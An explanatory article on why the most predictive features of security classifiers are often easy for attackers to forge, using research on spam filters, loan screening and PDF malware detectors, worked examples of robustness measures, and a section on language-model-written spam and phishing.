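# Predictive power against ease of forgery in security classifiers

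## Why predictive features are often easy to forge

A security classifier is a program that sorts items into malicious and harmless. The items may be e-mails, PDF files, phone apps, social network accounts or chatbot prompts. The program uses features, which are measured properties of each item, such as the words in an e-mail or the permissions an app requests. Engineers usually build these classifiers by machine learning, in which a computer learns from labelled past examples how much weight to give each feature. Malware detectors built this way sometimes exceed 99% accuracy on such examples, as Tong, Li and colleagues note in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017).

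Security differs from most other uses of machine learning because attackers want the classifier to mistake malicious items for harmless ones, and they control many of the features it uses. The features that best separate past attacks from harmless items are often easy for attackers to change, so a classifier built on them can do very well in tests and fail once attackers adapt.

### A spam filter with one feature

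*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter, about one line of code long, that flags every message containing the word "click". On Graham's own mail, it caught 79.7% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of other messages.

The feature here is whether the word appears, and the classifier is the rule that acts on it. The detection rate, the share of malicious items a classifier flags, is 79.7%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 1.2%. Graham kept about 4,000 spam and 4,000 genuine emails, so the rule would stop roughly 3,200 spams and lose about 50 genuine emails. Graham judged that for most users, losing a genuine email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam, and that the danger grows as filters improve, because people stop checking what the filter has caught.

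A program can choose the words itself. In the simplest form of training, it counts how often each word occurs in a pile of spam and in a pile of legitimate mail, then gives the most weight to the words with the most lopsided counts. When Graham tried this, he found that the code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. A standard classifier is one trained this way, for accuracy on past data and with no allowance for forgery.

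A spammer who learns about the rule can write the same offer without the word "click". Changing a malicious item so that a trained classifier passes it as harmless is called evasion, and an attacker who changes features in response to the classifier in use is called an adaptive attacker. The one-word filter has a respectable detection rate but almost no robustness, which is how well detection holds up when attackers forge features.

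### Where the overlap comes from

Training gives a feature weight if it is common in one class and rare in the other, regardless of why. Sometimes the difference exists because the attack cannot work without the feature, but very often it exists only because of attackers' habits.

Tong and colleagues attribute many of the strongest correlations to attacker "laziness". Their example is whether a PDF file names an author. Office software commonly fills in that field, while someone assembling a malicious file has no particular reason to, so a missing name is a useful sign of malice. But the attacker can add a name in a moment without changing what the file does when a victim opens it.

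One of the early learned spam filters relied on similar signs. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) started with a filter that used only the words of each message, then added about 35 telltale phrases and about 20 other features. They noted that most junk mail arrived at night, that most of it had no attachments, and that its subject lines were full of dollar signs and exclamation marks. On 251 test messages, the full set of features raised the detection rate from 94.3% to 98.3% and cut the false positive rate from 6.6% to zero. The team thought of most of the 20 or so other features in one short brainstorming meeting. Several of these would also have been easy for senders to change, since they could make the same offer at noon and with ordinary punctuation.

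The features an attack needs tend to be ones that harmless items need too. A PDF that runs a malicious script depends on parts of the file format that ordinary documents also use, and a feature common to both classes is a poor predictor. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick eight features for one PDF detector, only three were conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack.

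Timing probably matters too. Attackers have no reason to disguise a feature until some classifier uses it. Training data therefore tend to show attackers when they are least careful, and a habit that has never led to detection will look like a very reliable signal.

Predictive features are not always easy to forge. Graham argued for filtering on content because spammers can get around other barriers but still have to deliver their message. They write lurid sales pitches because these bring in customers, and even so the response rate was at best 15 per million. A spammer who tones down the pitch to get past a filter loses some of those few replies. That loss is an example of forging cost, which is whatever an attacker must spend or give up to change a feature's value while the attack still works. A spammer who drops the word "click" loses almost no replies, while one who drops any mention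 of what is for sale loses nearly all of them.

### The first formal accounts

Formal study of the problem dates from the middle of the 2000s, and it began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each feature has a price for changing it from one value to another, and the cost of turning an item x into a disguised version x′ is the sum of the prices:

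W(x, x′) = W₁(x₁, x′₁) + W₂(x₂, x′₂) + … + Wₙ(xₙ, x′ₙ)

The adversary looks for the disguise with the fewest drawbacks that will get past the classifier, and uses it only if the gain from getting through outweighs those drawbacks. For example, a spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. In the simplest version, the simulated spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. A standard filter missed 94 of the spams before the attack and all 481 after it. Under the same attack, a second filter, designed to account for the possibility that a message was disguised spam, missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. That recovery is impressive but depends on a strong assumption, since the second filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's strategy and of how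 hard each change was for the spammer to make, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed.

The experiment also exposes a gap in the argument that spammers must deliver their message. All 481 of those spams still contained their full sales pitch, but the added words outweighed it. A feature that is hard to forge gives little protection if easily forged features can cancel it out.

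Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, with each side responding to the other. In the version where spammers added words, the game never settled. The words they used as camouflage stopped indicating legitimate email, so spammers dropped them, and the words then began to indicate legitimate email again.

A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker has to learn about it by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through. They wrote the attacker's cost as

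a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send, x is the one actually sent, and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. The price attached to the product's name, they suggested, would be higher than the price attached to most other words.

In their experiment, Lowd and Meek counted each word added or disguised as one change. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. When the attacker could draw on a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median number of changes needed was 23 against the first filter and 10 against the second. These figures leave out the runs in which the search never started, about a sixth of them for the first filter and over a quarter for the second. Lowd and Meek traced the gap to the second filter's heavier weighting of a few very predictive words, which meant that a few changes were enough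 to defeat it.

### Why accuracy on past data misses the problem

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back part of the labelled data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part held back. This assumes that the items the classifier meets in use will follow the same statistical distribution as the data collected earlier. Zhang, Chan and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2016) that attackers break this assumption on purpose. For example, the spammers who wrote the held-back messages had never encountered the filter under test, so those messages contain no response to it, however the data is split.

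Testing on newer messages is only of limited help. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on messages that had all arrived after the training messages, but the senders were not reacting to the filter because it was not yet in use. Dalvi and colleagues explained that learning methods that allow for gradual change in the data also fall short, because they do not allow for change that depends on the classifier itself.

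Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, showed that an ordinary test can miss large differences in how well spam filters withstand attack. They built eight filters by combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words, and trained them all on the same 10,000 e-mails. The filters performed almost identically on the next 10,000 e-mails, so a designer relying on that test could have picked any of them. The researchers then simulated a spammer who added or disguised a growing number of words in each spam e-mail. All the filters eventually failed completely, after between 30 and 50 changes, but they declined at very different rates, and one of the filters with the largest vocabulary beat the rest at every level of attack. The simulated spammer knew each filter's exact weights, which few real spammers would,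 so the number of changes needed is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, and the ranking of the filters is the more useful result.

### Two features, worked through

A small invented example shows the mechanism with nothing hidden. Suppose that half of all items are malicious and that there are two features. Feature A is cheap to forge and appears in 95% of malicious items and 2% of harmless ones. Feature B is costly to forge and appears in 70% of malicious items and 10% of harmless ones. Within each class the two are independent, so that among malicious items, for instance, those with A are no more likely than the others to have B. Out of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless items, the combinations come out like this:

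| Features present | Malicious items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 665 | 2 |
| A only | 285 | 18 |
| B only | 35 | 98 |
| Neither | 15 | 882 |

The most accurate rule flags every combination in which malicious items outnumber harmless ones, which here means the two rows that contain A. B does not change the result, so a standard classifier with access to both features ends up using only A. It classifies 96.5% of items correctly but ignores B, the only feature that attackers would find hard to change.

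Forging A means getting rid of it. If every attacker does so, a classifier that relies on A catches nothing and still flags 2% of harmless items, which leaves it 49% accurate, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Other rules fare differently:

| Rule for flagging | Detection rate, no forging | False positive rate | Accuracy, no forging | Accuracy, all attackers forge A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% | 96.5% | 49% |
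| B | 70% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| A or B | 98.5% | 11.8% | 93.4% | 79.1% |
| A and B | 66.5% | 0.2% | 83.2% | 49.9% |

Flagging on either feature, rather than on A alone, lowers accuracy by about three points when no attackers forge A, but keeps most of the remaining accuracy when they do. If a share f of attackers forge A, the accuracy of A alone is 96.5 − 47.5f per cent, and that of "A or B" is 93.35 − 14.25f per cent. "A or B" is therefore more accurate once more than about 9.5% of attackers forge A.

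The drawback of "A or B" is a higher false positive rate, nearly 12% instead of 2%. How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. If only one item in ten were malicious, "A or B" would be less accurate than A alone however many attackers forged. Even if all of them did, its accuracy would be 86.4%, against 88.2% for A alone, although A alone would then catch no attacks. Since a classifier can score well on accuracy without catching any attacks, it is useful to look at detection rate and false positive rate separately.

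The last row of the table shows that how a classifier combines its features matters as much as which features it has. B is hard to forge, and requiring both A and B produces hardly any false alarms. But under full forging this rule detects nothing, because an attacker only has to remove A and doesn't need to forge B.

Biggio and colleagues found a related flaw in a real system that checked identity by fingerprint and face. The system combined the two match scores into one overall score, so an excellent match on one trait could make up for a poor match on the other. An impostor could therefore get in by faking only one trait, although many people in the field believed that both were necessary. At a setting that admitted 90% of genuine users, the system wrongly accepted one impostor in a thousand. With a perfect copy of the user's face, an impostor got in 10% of the time, and with a perfect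 copy of the fingerprint, about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated these copies by using the genuine user's own score, which they grant may overstate how good real fakes are.

### Putting a number on robustness

Accuracy under full forging is one way to compare rules, but it requires a guess about which features attackers will forge. A different measure asks how much work evasion takes. Zhang and colleagues use a quantity known as hardness of evasion, the average smallest number of feature changes that lets a malicious item pass. For a malicious item x, let g(x) be the classifier's malice score, with items passing as harmless when the score is below zero, and let c(x′, x) be the number of features that differ between x and an altered version x′. Then

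H = average over malicious items x of [ the smallest c(x′, x) for which g(x′) < 0 ]

An item that already passes counts as zero changes. In the two-feature example, the rule that flags on A has a hardness of 0.95, because 95% of malicious items need one change and the rest need none. Hardness is 1.65 for "A or B", because an item with both features must lose both, and 0.665 for "A and B".

The rule that flags on B alone scores 0.70, lower than A alone, even though B is harder to forge, because a plain count treats every change as equally hard. The formula allows other choices of c, so c can reflect how hard each feature is to forge. If removing B is ten times as hard as removing A, the hardness of B alone becomes 7.0 and that of "A or B" becomes 7.95, while A alone stays at 0.95. "A and B" stays at 0.665, because the attacker can still evade it by removing only A. Counting changes is a reasonable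 shortcut where every change is about equally hard, as may be roughly true of words in an e-mail, but elsewhere it can rank the rules in the wrong order.

### Adversarial retraining

Designers have often dealt with evasion after the fact. They collect the new attacks, train the classifier again, and wait for attackers to move. Biggio and colleagues argue for simulating the attacks before the classifier goes into use, and adversarial retraining is a way of building such simulations into the training itself. Tong and colleagues describe it as a loop:

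1. Start with an ordinary trained classifier.
2. Run a simulated evasion attack on each malicious item in the training data.
3. Add the altered items to the training data, still labelled malicious and with duplicates removed, and train again.
4. Repeat until the attack produces nothing new, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed.

In the two-feature example, the first classifier flags items with A, so the simulated attack copies the 950 malicious items that have A, strips A from the copies and adds them to the data. The data now contains 700 malicious items with only B (the original 35 plus 665 copies) and 98 harmless ones, so the retrained classifier flags items with only B. It lets items with neither feature pass, because 300 of them are malicious and 882 are harmless. After one round, the rule has changed from "flag on A" to "flag on A or B". If the simulated attacker can forge only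 A, the next round yields nothing new and the loop stops.

Suppose instead that the simulated attacker can also remove B effortlessly. The second round then adds another 700 malicious copies with neither feature, which makes 1,000 malicious against 882 harmless. The classifier trained on that data flags everything. Retraining against an attacker who can do anything has made the classifier useless, and the only remedy is to assume more realistic limits on what attackers can do.

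Simulated attacks commonly alter the numbers that describe a file rather than the file itself, on the assumption that small total changes are easy to make and large ones are hard. Tong and colleagues question this assumption because an attacker can pad a file with any amount of inert material, which counts as a very large change, and the attack will still run. Removing a single script tag counts as a tiny change, but it may leave the attacker with a file that does nothing.

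## Spam filters that score words

Most early learned spam filters gave each word a numerical weight and added up the weights of the words in a message. If the total passed a threshold, the message went to the spam folder. A classifier that adds up weighted features is called linear.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out the arithmetic for naive Bayes, then the most popular kind of spam filter. Apart from some usually small terms for absent words, the score is

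score = log [P(spam) / P(genuine)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | genuine)]

where the sum runs over the words in the message and P(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word.

In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the threshold is also zero. A word that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of genuine mail has a weight of log 20, or about 3. A word with those rates reversed has a weight of about −3. A spam message with two words of the first kind scores about 6. Adding three words of the second kind lowers the score to about −3, so the filter lets the message through.

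Spammers can easily change both kinds of word. If they misspell a suspicious word or pick a milder one, most readers will still understand the offer. Adding innocent words is even easier, since readers can skip them. Because the filter is linear, an innocent word lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains, so enough of them will outweigh any suspicious ones.

Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words must be added to a spam message to get it past a filter. They again used 500,000 Hotmail messages, and set each filter to a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, partly because users mislabelled their mail, according to Lowd and Meek. Besides naive Bayes, they tested a maximum entropy filter, which sets all its weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. It missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes. The table gives the number of added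 words that got half of the blocked spam through.

| Test messages the attacker could send | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| More than 60,000 | 29 | 9 |

The more accurate filter held up slightly better than naive Bayes against an attacker with no feedback, but was much weaker against one with feedback. Adding its most innocent word gave a typical blocked spam 63% of the change in score it needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them as padding.

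Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked for Lowd and Meek. Their attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to nearly 100%, but after retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much as before the attacks. However, the simulated spammer did not make new word lists to use against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek assume, "and hope", that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

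Retraining can also make a filter mark genuine mail as spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an early test in which researchers trained a filter on spam padded with common English words, and its false positive rate rose. The researchers suggested ignoring common words, or moving a word's weight towards neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses it. In effect, this sets weights by how hard a word is to forge as well as by its predictive power.

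### Why a shorter word list is easier to evade

Designers rarely use every word, because a shorter list makes a filter faster and less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. They choose the list in a step called feature selection, which usually keeps the words that most improve accuracy.

Suppose that every spam message contains the words "pharmacy", "refill", "dose" and "pills", that no genuine message contains any of them, and that the filter flags any message with at least one. "Pharmacy" alone gives perfect accuracy, so ordinary feature selection drops the other three words. A spammer then has to change only one word to evade the filter, instead of four.

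Real words overlap less neatly, but the effect still appears in tests. Of the eight spam filters that Biggio and colleagues attacked, one with the largest vocabulary held up best. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, varied the length of the list directly. They started with 3,000 features from the Enron e-mails, a public collection of company mail with spam mixed in, and made lists of the 5 to 1,000 features whose frequency differed most between spam and genuine mail. They trained four kinds of classifier on each list and then simulated a spammer's response.

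Without an attack, the error rate was lowest at a certain length, where a designer would normally stop. Under attack, the best length tended to be greater. When much of the incoming mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors.

### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues build the attacker into the selection itself. They look for the word list that maximizes

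G + λS

where G is the filter's accuracy without an attack, S is its hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much hardness counts relative to accuracy. For spam, the procedure starts with an empty list:

1. Try adding each unused word to the list, and train a filter on each of the resulting lists.
2. Estimate G for each filter by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.
3. Estimate S by simulating an attack on each spam and counting the fewest word changes that get it through.
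4. Divide every S by the largest S in the round, so that it runs from 0 to 1, as G does.
5. Keep the word that gives the highest G + λS, and repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and only two candidate words remain, "refill" and "hello". Adding "refill" would give 96% accuracy and a hardness of 2, while adding "hello" would give 95% and a hardness of 3. The totals are 0.96 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1.29 for "refill" and 0.95 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1.45 for "hello", so the procedure picks "hello", while ordinary selection would pick "refill". A λ of 0.5 gives hardness a lot of weight, since "refill" would need a lead of almost 17 points in accuracy to win.

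To keep that in check, Zhang and colleagues tried three values of λ and chose the highest that lowered detection by at most one percentage point when nobody attacks, which was 0.5. They used the TREC 2007 collection, a public benchmark of 25,220 genuine e-mails and 50,199 spams. The first 5,000 e-mails yielded more than 20,000 words, which they cut to 500 by an ordinary measure of predictive power to save computing time. Even then, the method takes a lot of computation, because picking 100 words out of 500 means comparing 45,050 lists, each with several rounds of training and a simulated attack on every spam. The cut may also have limited the gains, since it removed many words that were redundant for accuracy but might have made evasion harder.

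They compared the new filters with filters whose words were chosen by ordinary selection, using lists of 100 to 400 words and a false positive rate of 1%. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message, and either knew the filter exactly or worked from an imitation trained on 500 e-mails.

The published detection rates are curves on a graph, without exact figures. With no attack, the two kinds of filter detected about the same share of spam. Ordinary selection was occasionally ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin. When the spammer changed words, the adversary-aware filters detected significantly more spam at both levels of knowledge. But with up to 20 changes, even a spammer working from an imitation could get through almost every time if they knew which words were on the list.

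Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate robustness without simulating attacks. Across 200 filters, the evenness of the weights had almost no correlation with how hard a filter was to evade, although some earlier researchers had taken evenly spread weights as a sign of robustness.

The method gave less clear results on malicious PDF files, where the features were counts of 114 keywords and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Few of the improvements were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector exactly, but most were when the attacker had only an imitation of it. The method mainly picked keywords that are more common in malicious files, which makes sense because the attacker could not remove them.

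### Attackers who swap one word for another

Measuring a spammer's work by counting changed words assumes that every change adds work. Li and Vorobeychik argue that this overstates the work, because many words have a near equivalent that serves the spammer equally well. For example, "cash" can replace "money", and "claerance" can replace "clearance" because readers still recognize it. Li and Vorobeychik call this kind of replacement feature cross-substitution.

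To model it, they put each word i in a class Fᵢ with its acceptable substitutes, and define the spammer's cost as

c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ × [the smallest |x′ⱼ − xᵢ| among the words j in Fᵢ that the spammer has changed]

Here x is the message the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the one actually sent, and aᵢ is the importance of word i. Each entry in x and x′ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. Replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes under Lowd and Meek's earlier formula but as none under this one, because "cash" is present in the new message just as "money" was in the old.

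A short word list makes such swaps more useful because the substitute is less likely to be on it. Replacing "money" with "cash" removes one sign of spam, but adds another if the list includes both words. In the Enron test, letter changes made evasion much easier than the older formula implied, and the gap grew with the number of substitutes per word.

The simpler of their two remedies merges each class into a single feature, which is present if any member of the class is. Swapping "cash" for "money" then leaves the filter's features unchanged. On the Enron e-mails, this remedy often did significantly better than two earlier methods designed to resist adversaries. On Ling-spam, a collection of mail from a linguistics list, it did relatively poorly, although an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error rate there. Merging probably loses information when members of a class differ in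 how well they predict spam, and it covers only the substitutes the designer has thought of.

Their other remedy treats training as a game. The designer commits to a set of weights, and each spammer responds with the easiest disguise that gets through, or sends the original message if every such disguise takes too much effort. The program then adds these disguised messages to its set of attacks, recomputes the weights and repeats until it finds no new attacks. It also penalizes large weights, which drives many weights to zero, so it selects words as it trains. As the simulated spammers became stronger, the program kept more words.

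The game-based filter beat every alternative on Enron, Ling-spam and a set of web advertisements. But in the main comparisons each spammer could send only 5 or 10 test messages, while the most persistent attackers in Lowd and Meek's experiments sent more than 60,000. A real spammer who sent that many might do considerably better against the filter.

### Features that keep their value after forging

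Some features, such as lists of trusted and blocked sender addresses, work well against spam but take the defender a lot of effort to build and maintain. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) offers a way to estimate whether such a feature will still be useful once attackers respond to it.

In their model, the attacker first changes the features of malicious items in whatever way earns the most, given that forging reduces the profit from each item that gets through. The designer then retunes the classifier to the changed data. This leads to an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing strategy, and the error rate at that point measures a feature's long-run value.

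One of their examples compares three features, each used alone. Half of all items are malicious. Each feature averages 1 among harmless items and has the same spread in both classes. The errors before forging follow from those distributions.

| Average among malicious items | Profit lost per unit of forging | Error before forging | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 15.9% | 16% |
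| 3.5 | 45% | 10.6% | 13% |
| 4 | None | 6.7% | 23% |

In the long run, the best feature is the one that falls between the others in both predictive power and difficulty of forgery. The feature that separates the classes best at the start ends up the worst, because spammers can forge it without effort. The feature that is hardest to forge is not the best either, because it was a weaker predictor from the start.

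A larger simulation imitated spam filtering with 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether a message comes from a blocked address. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimated the long-run error of all 2,300 possible sets of three features and found that it ranged from 5% to 51%. The most predictive feature, present in 99% of spam and 1% of genuine mail, had the lightest penalty for forging and belonged to the worst set. Another feature, present in 99% of spam and 5% of genuine mail, had the heaviest penalty and belonged to all ten of the best sets. The researchers chose these penalties and did not test any real address lists. The simulation therefore supports paying for a feature that is hard to forge, but does not show whether address lists are hard to forge.

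The real data came from an online lender. Applicants can lie on a loan form, and this lender reliably checked the information in their credit reports but never checked home ownership. Using 15 features of 5,850 applications, a naive Bayes classifier separated good loans from bad with 89.95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 61% when simulated applicants could forge everything for free. It was 72.28% when they had to pay $500 for each step of improvement in five of the features, including the credit score. Penalties of $300 to $600 gave similar results. A classifier with only half of the features, chosen for their accuracy after forging, reached 70.92%.

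The starting figure of 89.95% probably overstates how well the classifier works, because many of the "bad loans" were applications that the site had removed and whose incomes and credit scores the researchers had lowered by hand. The drop under forging and the partial recovery are more informative. A lender can recover some of the loss by checking more answers, but a mail provider cannot make a word harder to write.

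### How real spammers have responded

All the attackers so far have been simulated. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) studied real spam using SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. SpamAssassin adds up scores from hundreds of rules, each checking for one sign of spam, and usually flags a message if the total is above 5. The team ran six releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off the rules that depended on outside information, such as address blacklists.

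The rules introduced in each release matched less and less spam after it came out, except for those in the newest release, probably because spammers had not yet had time to react. Some signs nearly vanished, with invalid Outlook message identifiers falling from 23% of spam to 1% and subject lines all in capitals from 13% to 1%. Spammers can easily fix both, and neither helps to sell anything. Other signs became more common even though the filter now had rules for them. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, rose from 1% to 5%.

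Some of the decline might have happened anyway. Developers write rules for tactics that are common at the time, and a tactic at its peak is more likely to fall than to rise. Guerra and colleagues also mention that Sullivan analyzed 2,500 spams in 2004 and concluded that spam changes slowly. On the other hand, Pu and Webb had described the same two patterns, extinction and co-existence, in 2006. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman (2008) formally defined these patterns and looked for them in another 169,274 spams.

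Spammers adapt at different speeds. In 2010, about 60% of spam best matched the newest release of SpamAssassin, while the rest matched more rules in an older one. About 12% of the spam in the collection mostly got past every release before 2009, and another 11% mostly got past all six releases. SpamAssassin would presumably have stopped some of these messages if its address blacklists had been switched on.

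### Filters facing machine-written mail

Large language models have made it very cheap to reword a whole e-mail, changing many words at once. When researchers had a model reword spam, SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of the messages, and the rewording cost 0.17 cents per e-mail. A simpler attack, dictionary-based word replacement, succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Swapping isolated words may therefore be less effective against a complete filter than Li and Vorobeychik's experiments suggest.

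Disguising spam may no longer reduce replies either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which e-mails that a model had tailored to each recipient drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, at minimal extra cost. The experiment did not test filters. But if phishers can use a model to write personal messages that avoid suspicious words and still get replies, Graham's case for filtering on content is weaker.

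Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models were writing at least 51% of spam by April 2025. They put the share at 14% for business e-mail compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), attackers also appear to test different wordings to see which get past defenses and attract more clicks.

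If so, they are adapting to filters, although they could also be rewording copies of a message just to make a mass mailing look less uniform. The study cannot show how well any of this works, because it covered only e-mails that Barracuda had caught. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that public data on such incidents remains scarce. Its evidence that machine-written phishing gets past conventional filters consists of reports from security analysts.

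Some defenders undo easy changes to a message before they score it. The phishing detector in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) first corrects misspellings and splits words that have run together. This makes it harder to disguise individual words, but a fluent machine-written message has few errors to correct.

Machine-written phishing still carries signs that a classifier can learn. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. It reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 machine-written phishing e-mails. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged messages that are malicious.

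Language models can also filter e-mail. Schneier (2026) reports in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached 97.25% detection accuracy on 381 e-mails with no false positives. That sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of around 1%, at which a large provider would lose a lot of legitimate mail.

In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of text-message spam, the older model GPT-4 was 98.7% accurate on the original messages and 98.7% to 99.7% accurate on messages altered to fool filters. The alterations never lowered its accuracy, so they were probably a poor match for the model's weaknesses. An adaptive attacker would look for those weaknesses and reword messages until one got through. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) lists the robustness of such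 filters among understudied topics.

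## PDF malware detectors and the features an attack must keep

Someone who builds a malicious PDF has less freedom than a spammer, who can find a substitute for almost any word. The file has to make the victim's PDF reader do something harmful, usually by running a script, and it cannot do that without certain parts. A detector that relies on those parts should therefore be hard to evade. Tong and colleagues tested this idea on four PDF detectors and found that the required parts are more useful for guiding a detector's training than as the sole basis for detection.

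### Detectors that use structure and detectors that use content

A PDF file consists of numbered objects, such as pages, images and scripts. These objects refer to one another, forming a tree with a single root. A structural path is the chain of names that leads from the root to an object. For example, /Pages/Count leads to the number of pages, and /OpenAction/JS to a script that runs when someone opens the document.

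Structure-based detectors use these paths as features. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) introduced the detector that later researchers call SL2013. Each of its 6,087 features records whether a file contains a particular common path. It does not analyze what scripts do, because attackers have many ways to disguise code. In laboratory tests it detected 99.88% of malicious files with almost no false positives. During a ten-week trial with weekly retraining, it beat the best antivirus engine on the scanning site VirusTotal in seven weeks, tied in one and lost in two. Hidost, a later version, merges paths that mean the same thing and has 961 features.

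PDFRate is a content-based detector with 202 features, including the file's size, the number of characters in the author's name and the number of times certain keywords occur. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an accuracy of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.2% for PDFRate on Contagio, a public collection of malicious and harmless PDFs. Only 135 of the features are public, so Tong and colleagues used a copy of PDFRate built from those.

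The designers of both kinds of detector expected them to be robust. Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*, relied on PDFRate's wide range of features for this. Šrndić and Laskov argued that an attacker who knew which paths marked a file as malicious could not easily remove them, because the attack might stop working. They also simulated attackers who added harmless-looking paths, and fewer than 0.025% of those attempts succeeded against their best learning method.

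However, some of SL2013's most predictive features were paths that malicious files lacked. Attackers tended to leave out metadata to keep their files small, and many of their files were badly formed and had no page count. An attacker can add these missing paths as easily as an author's name.

### Testing with files that still work

The main attack in Tong and colleagues' study is EvadeML, an automated program built by earlier researchers. It produces altered versions of a malicious file, guided only by the score the detector gives each version. It can remove material as well as add it, which most earlier attacks could not. An altered file counts as a success only if it still behaves maliciously in a sandbox, an isolated system where researchers can safely open dangerous files. Tong and colleagues call an attack realizable if an attacker could carry it out in a real file that still does harm.

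Evasion robustness here is the share of 100 malicious test files for which the attack fails. SL2013 scored 16%, and Hidost and PDFRate each scored 2%. An earlier team had reported 0% for SL2013, but a bug in their software gave the detector the wrong feature values.

Hidost did worse than SL2013, although its designers had reworked it partly to make it harder to evade. This may be because it has less than a sixth as many features, as spam filters with short word lists were also easier to evade. But the two detectors differ in other ways that could explain the result.

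### Finding the features an attack needs

To find conserved features, those that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack, Tong and colleagues could not rely on past data, which shows only how often a feature occurs and not what it does. They experimented on the files themselves:

1. Take a malicious file, delete one object, and open the result in the sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the matching feature is not conserved.
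2. If the malicious behavior has stopped, put an object from a harmless file in the same place and test again. If the behavior is still absent, the feature is conserved for that file.
3. Repeat for every object and for many malicious files, then combine the results into one list.

The last step needs a rule, because one attack may depend on a feature that another can do without. Tong and colleagues dropped a feature if the files that did not need it outnumbered those that did by at least three to one. If 12 files need a feature and 20 do not, the feature stays on the list, because 20 is less than three times 12. If only 5 files needed it and 30 did not, they would drop it, along with any features that depend on it.

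This left 8 conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, 7 out of 961 for Hidost, and 4 out of 135 for a version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features. Four of SL2013's eight concern JavaScript, the language of most scripts in PDFs. The others include the path to the document's pages, which ordinary files also have.

Statistical selection finds few of the conserved features. For SL2013, a standard method chose eight features, only three of them conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight of SL2013's conserved ones. To include all the conserved features for the other detectors, it had to keep 154 features for Hidost and 83 for PDFRate, more than half of PDFRate's total.

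The procedure removes objects one at a time, so an attacker might still be able to change several together and keep the attack working. It also works only for yes-or-no features. Deleting an object either removes a path or leaves it in place, but it is harder to define what an attack must preserve about a file's size or a keyword count.

### A detector with only conserved features

Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 on only its eight conserved features, and EvadeML failed to evade it with any of the 100 files. But at a false positive rate of 4%, this detector missed 11% of malware in the ordinary test.

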